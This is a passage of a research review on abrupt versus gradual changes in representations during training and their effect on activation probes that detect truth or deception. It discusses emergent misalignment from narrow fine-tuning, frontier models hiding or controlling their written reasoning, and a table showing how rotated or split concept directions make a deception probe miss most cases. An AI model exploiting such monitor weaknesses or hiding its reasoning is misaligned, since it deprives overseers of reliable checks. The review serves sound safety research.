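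Gradient descent with N = 1,000 agreed well with the theory, but Cui and colleagues started it close to the solution they wanted to test. From a random start, training could reach either minimum or get stuck in another one. The theory identifies the best solution but doesn't predict which one training will find. A network could keep using position well past the threshold, much as the Hopfield network can recall patterns that no longer have the lowest energy. The theory also compares networks trained on different amounts of data and doesn't follow one network through training.

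### Wider networks learn features in order of strength

In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025), Barbier, Camilli and colleagues studied a network closer to the size of real ones, with N inputs and a hidden layer whose width is proportional to N. A teacher network again generates the examples. Each of its hidden neurons stands for one feature, and an output weight v sets how strongly that feature affects the answer. The student has on the order of N² weights to learn, so the load is P/N². The order parameter is the overlap between the student's weights and the teacher's, calculated separately for each value of v.

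When examples are scarce, the student learns only combinations of the teacher's features. It can make fairly good predictions from these combinations without representing any single feature. Once P/N² passes a critical value, some of the student's neurons start to align with individual neurons of the teacher, which Barbier and colleagues call specialisation.

Networks learn strong features before weak ones. If all the output weights are equal, almost all the neurons specialise at the same transition. In an example where half of the features were three times as strong as the rest, the weak features emerged at a higher critical load than the strong ones. If strengths vary continuously, there are infinitely many transitions, and the total error could fall without any obvious jump even though each feature has its own threshold. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a particular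 concept developed smoothly. The same was true of the smooth loss curve in the toy model of superposition when width varied.

Training may also fail to reach the specialised solution. In some cases, a sampling algorithm found it only when it started from the teacher's own weights. In others, standard training found it, but the time needed grew exponentially with N. When strengths followed a bell curve, the simulations didn't show clearly whether the solution was hard to find. The theory closely matched simulations with 150 inputs, but Barbier and colleagues don't expect their formulas to be exact.

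### When truth becomes readable

These models show that sharp transitions are possible, but their features don't represent anything a monitor would need to detect. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) tracks a more relevant concept, whether a statement is true, through training.

They trained small transformers on pairs of statements that were either both true or both random. Each statement linked one of 512 subjects to one of 512 attributes, as "the capital of France" goes with "Paris". Recognising that the first statement is false helps to predict the second, because the correct attribute is then no more likely than any other. If a fraction ρ of the pairs are true, perfect knowledge of which kind a pair is reduces the loss by

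−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits,

assuming there are very many attributes. That is 1 bit when half the pairs are true, but only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, the value in the main experiment.

A one-layer transformer of width 256 memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches. At that point it predicted the correct attribute even after a false statement, and linear probes, which were fitted anew throughout training, could not yet separate true statements from false ones. The separation appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the model became less confident after false statements. The separation came later when false statements were rarer. It still appeared at ρ = 0.999, but not when every training statement was true.

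The memorised facts make the contributions of the subject and the attribute partly cancel in a true statement, which leaves a shorter vector than for a false one. A linear probe can't detect this difference in length. The network then rescales every vector to a standard length, which makes the parts that did not cancel relatively larger for a true statement. This turns the difference in length into a difference in direction, and the probe starts to work.

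Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same order, memorisation and then a linear encoding of truth, in small transformers trained on ordinary factual sentences. In one-layer models, the probe's accuracy rose, dipped and rose again. Linear classifiers also separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers of Llama 3 8B, but because that model was already trained, the test doesn't show how suddenly the encoding arose. The main experiment also doesn't show that the change becomes sharper in wider networks, as it would if it were a phase transition.

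### The disputed transition in emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues (2025) called this emergent misalignment. Two later studies reported a transition during the fine-tuning.

Turner and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest possible adapter, which changes the model along a single direction. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), they found in several model families that the adapter learned its direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. At each step, they compared how the adapter's weights changed over the steps just before and just after. A sudden turn in the direction of change marked the transition.

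Arnold and Lörch (2025) measured behaviour with order parameters borrowed from physics and found that it changed well after a peak in the gradient norm, the size of the training signal. If this delay is reliable, the peak could serve as an early warning of the change.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the transition in Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, and then on risky advice again. A language model judged its answers to eight harmless questions, 50 per question. The model became misaligned. The adapter also changed direction sharply near step 200 of the first phase, but this didn't coincide with a change in misalignment, and no similar turn appeared in the later phases. The gradient norm had no clear peak that predicted the change in behaviour either.

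Another abrupt change in the same experiment came from the data. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to undo the misalignment, and more risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. They also note that researchers lack a smooth, calibrated measure of alignment. Their own score counted an answer as misaligned only if the judge rated its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50, and cut-offs like these can make a change look more abrupt than it is.

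Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used a graded score instead. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, had another model rate completions from 0 to 10, and compared the averages with those of models fine-tuned on secure code. Only two of the open models became misaligned in both training runs. In one run of the larger one, DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference in average score stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then grew sharply. By then the model had learned 93% of the coding task.

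The delay in DeepSeek-V3.1 is hard to explain by the scoring alone, but the measurements were too many steps apart to tell a jump from a steep slope. The timing also varied between two runs of Qwen3-235B, where the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 in one and step 12 in the other. When the fine-tuning data contained reckless medical advice, all 12 models tested became misaligned early, while they were still learning the task.

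There is strong evidence of misaligned behaviour after narrow fine-tuning, at least in some large models, but weak evidence that a common internal transition accompanies it. None of these results shows what would happen to a deception probe fitted before the fine-tuning.

### Sudden behaviour from gradual representations

Behaviour can change abruptly even if the representation behind it changes slowly. In grokking, the best-studied example, a network answers all its training examples correctly but fails on new ones, then much later suddenly starts to get the new ones right.

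In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) separated the network's final linear layer, the readout, from everything before it. They studied three tasks: adding numbers modulo 113, combining permutations of five objects, and finding whether a hidden set of three bits contains an even or odd number of ones. They tracked the representation using the critical dimension, a measure from the work on concept manifolds that falls as categories become easier to separate.

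The critical dimension fell gradually throughout training. When it was measured on training examples, 20% to 80% of the fall came before test accuracy began to rise, depending on the task and the type of network. On test examples, the share was 5% to 50%. The representation was therefore improving before test accuracy rose, although where the share was only 5%, nearly all the improvement on test examples came later.

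The readout learned faster than the representation, but its updates were biased towards the training examples. In a good representation, examples with the same answer have similar activations. Before grokking, this was much more true of training examples than of test examples, which caused the bias. The bias faded as the representation caught up, and it was much smaller in versions of the tasks without grokking.

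An unusual training recipe caused the grokking in one earlier report, on images of handwritten digits. The researchers had multiplied the initial weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. Chou and colleagues found that the representation deteriorated during the long wait before test accuracy rose. Linear probes fitted to the activations became less accurate while the critical dimension increased. The delay and the deterioration disappeared with standard training.

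A monitor that reads the representation could therefore detect some changes before they affect behaviour. But a probe may stop working even when the network performs well in training. In the digits example, the representation got worse as the network fitted its training images.

### What would happen to an existing probe

A change in the representation could damage an existing probe in several ways. The table gives the rough size of each effect for the setting used earlier, a layer of width 4,096 with 50 other concepts active. The probe's output averages 1 when the concept is present, and the alarm goes off when the output exceeds ½.

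| What happens to the concept | Average reading | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 3 in a million |
| Its direction rotates by 45° | 0.71 | 3% |
| Its direction rotates by 60° | 0.5 | 50% |
| Its direction rotates by 75° | 0.26 | 98.5% |
| It splits evenly into two directions at right angles | 0.71 | 3% |
| It splits evenly into four | 0.5 | 50% |
| Its signal weakens by half | 0.5 | 50% |
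| It appears in a new, unrelated direction | 0 | Nearly all |

Even if the rotation were slow and steady, the probe would seem to fail suddenly. Its miss rate barely changes over the first 30°, but rises from 3% at 45° to almost 100% at 75°. The false-alarm rate gives no warning because it stays the same, as it does when activations are rescaled.

If the concept of deception split during training, so that deception by omission moved to a new direction while outright lying kept the old one, the probe would still pass any test made up only of outright lies. If a concept had no direction yet when a researcher fitted the probe, the probe might have learned only something correlated with it, and would keep reading that after the concept appeared in a different direction.

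If a concept's direction has rotated, fitting a new probe corrects for the change. A new probe can also find a concept that has appeared during training. If a concept has split into several directions, a separate probe for each works better than a single probe. Refitting may not help much if the concept has lost margin because its signal has weakened or interference has grown.

Researchers have directly observed only some of these changes. Ravfogel and colleagues saw an encoding of truth appear, and Chou and colleagues saw a representation lose separability in the digits example. Rao and colleagues saw the adapter's weights change direction, but that does not show that any concept rotated in the activations. The idea that a deception direction could rotate or split during training is an inference from geometry. The Ravfogel and Chou teams fitted new probes as training went on, so their results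 don't show how an old probe would have performed.

An operator with saved checkpoints could find out what changed by testing the old probe with its old threshold, the old probe with a new threshold, and a newly fitted probe, all on the same labelled texts. If a new threshold is enough, the strength of the signal has changed. If only the new probe works, the concept's direction has probably moved. If no linear probe works well, the concept has lost margin or is no longer linearly readable.

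### Gradual trends in written reasoning

The clearest evidence of gradual change concerns a different kind of monitor, one that reads a model's written reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A month earlier, OpenAI researchers found that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

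If monitors of written reasoning get worse as models get better at prediction, developers may be able to anticipate the decline. But such trends are measured across different models and averaged over many tasks, so an abrupt change in how one model represents one concept could easily go unnoticed. Written reasoning and activations can also change separately, since a model that stops writing down a step may still represent it internally.

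On balance, the evidence suggests that the representations activation monitors read change gradually as a whole, while particular concepts or mechanisms occasionally change abruptly. Grokking is evidence for the gradual change, and induction heads and the truth encodings are evidence for the abrupt changes. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small networks or simple tasks, and we can infer little from it about how often abrupt changes affect concepts that matter for safety.

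### Mapping the phases of training

AISI's Alignment Project, which sets out research problems for outside researchers, includes this question in its agenda. AISI's *Learning Theory* notes that training runs with identical architectures can end in qualitatively different solutions, for instance with or without deceptive tendencies. It asks whether researchers can map the important parts of the "phase diagram" across training setups, and breaks the problem into four questions:

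- Which large-scale variables distinguish the phases?
- Which training conditions, such as the learning-rate schedule or the order of the data, reliably lead to each phase?
- Can developers track these variables cheaply enough during large training runs to intervene early?
- Which interventions work, and is one at a critical moment enough or does training need continuous correction?

Another question in the agenda is whether measures of a model's complexity can predict "honesty phase-transitions". One candidate measure is the local learning coefficient, which reflects how freely the weights can change without raising the loss.

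The last of the four questions has partial answers. In five of the seven runs where training on insecure code caused misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it by stopping early, while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. With GPT-4o, they instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. Neither method requires knowing whether the change is a true phase transition.

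The first question is harder. Cui and colleagues could define θ because they had chosen q\* themselves, but nobody knows the corresponding direction for deception in a language model. A researcher could instead use the angle between probes fitted at successive checkpoints, or the critical dimension of the concept. Both measures would need labelled examples of deception at every checkpoint, and the correct labels could change as the model's beliefs and goals change. In reinforcement learning, the training data also change because they depend on what the model does. AISI says it knows of no prior work on how this affects phases and transitions.
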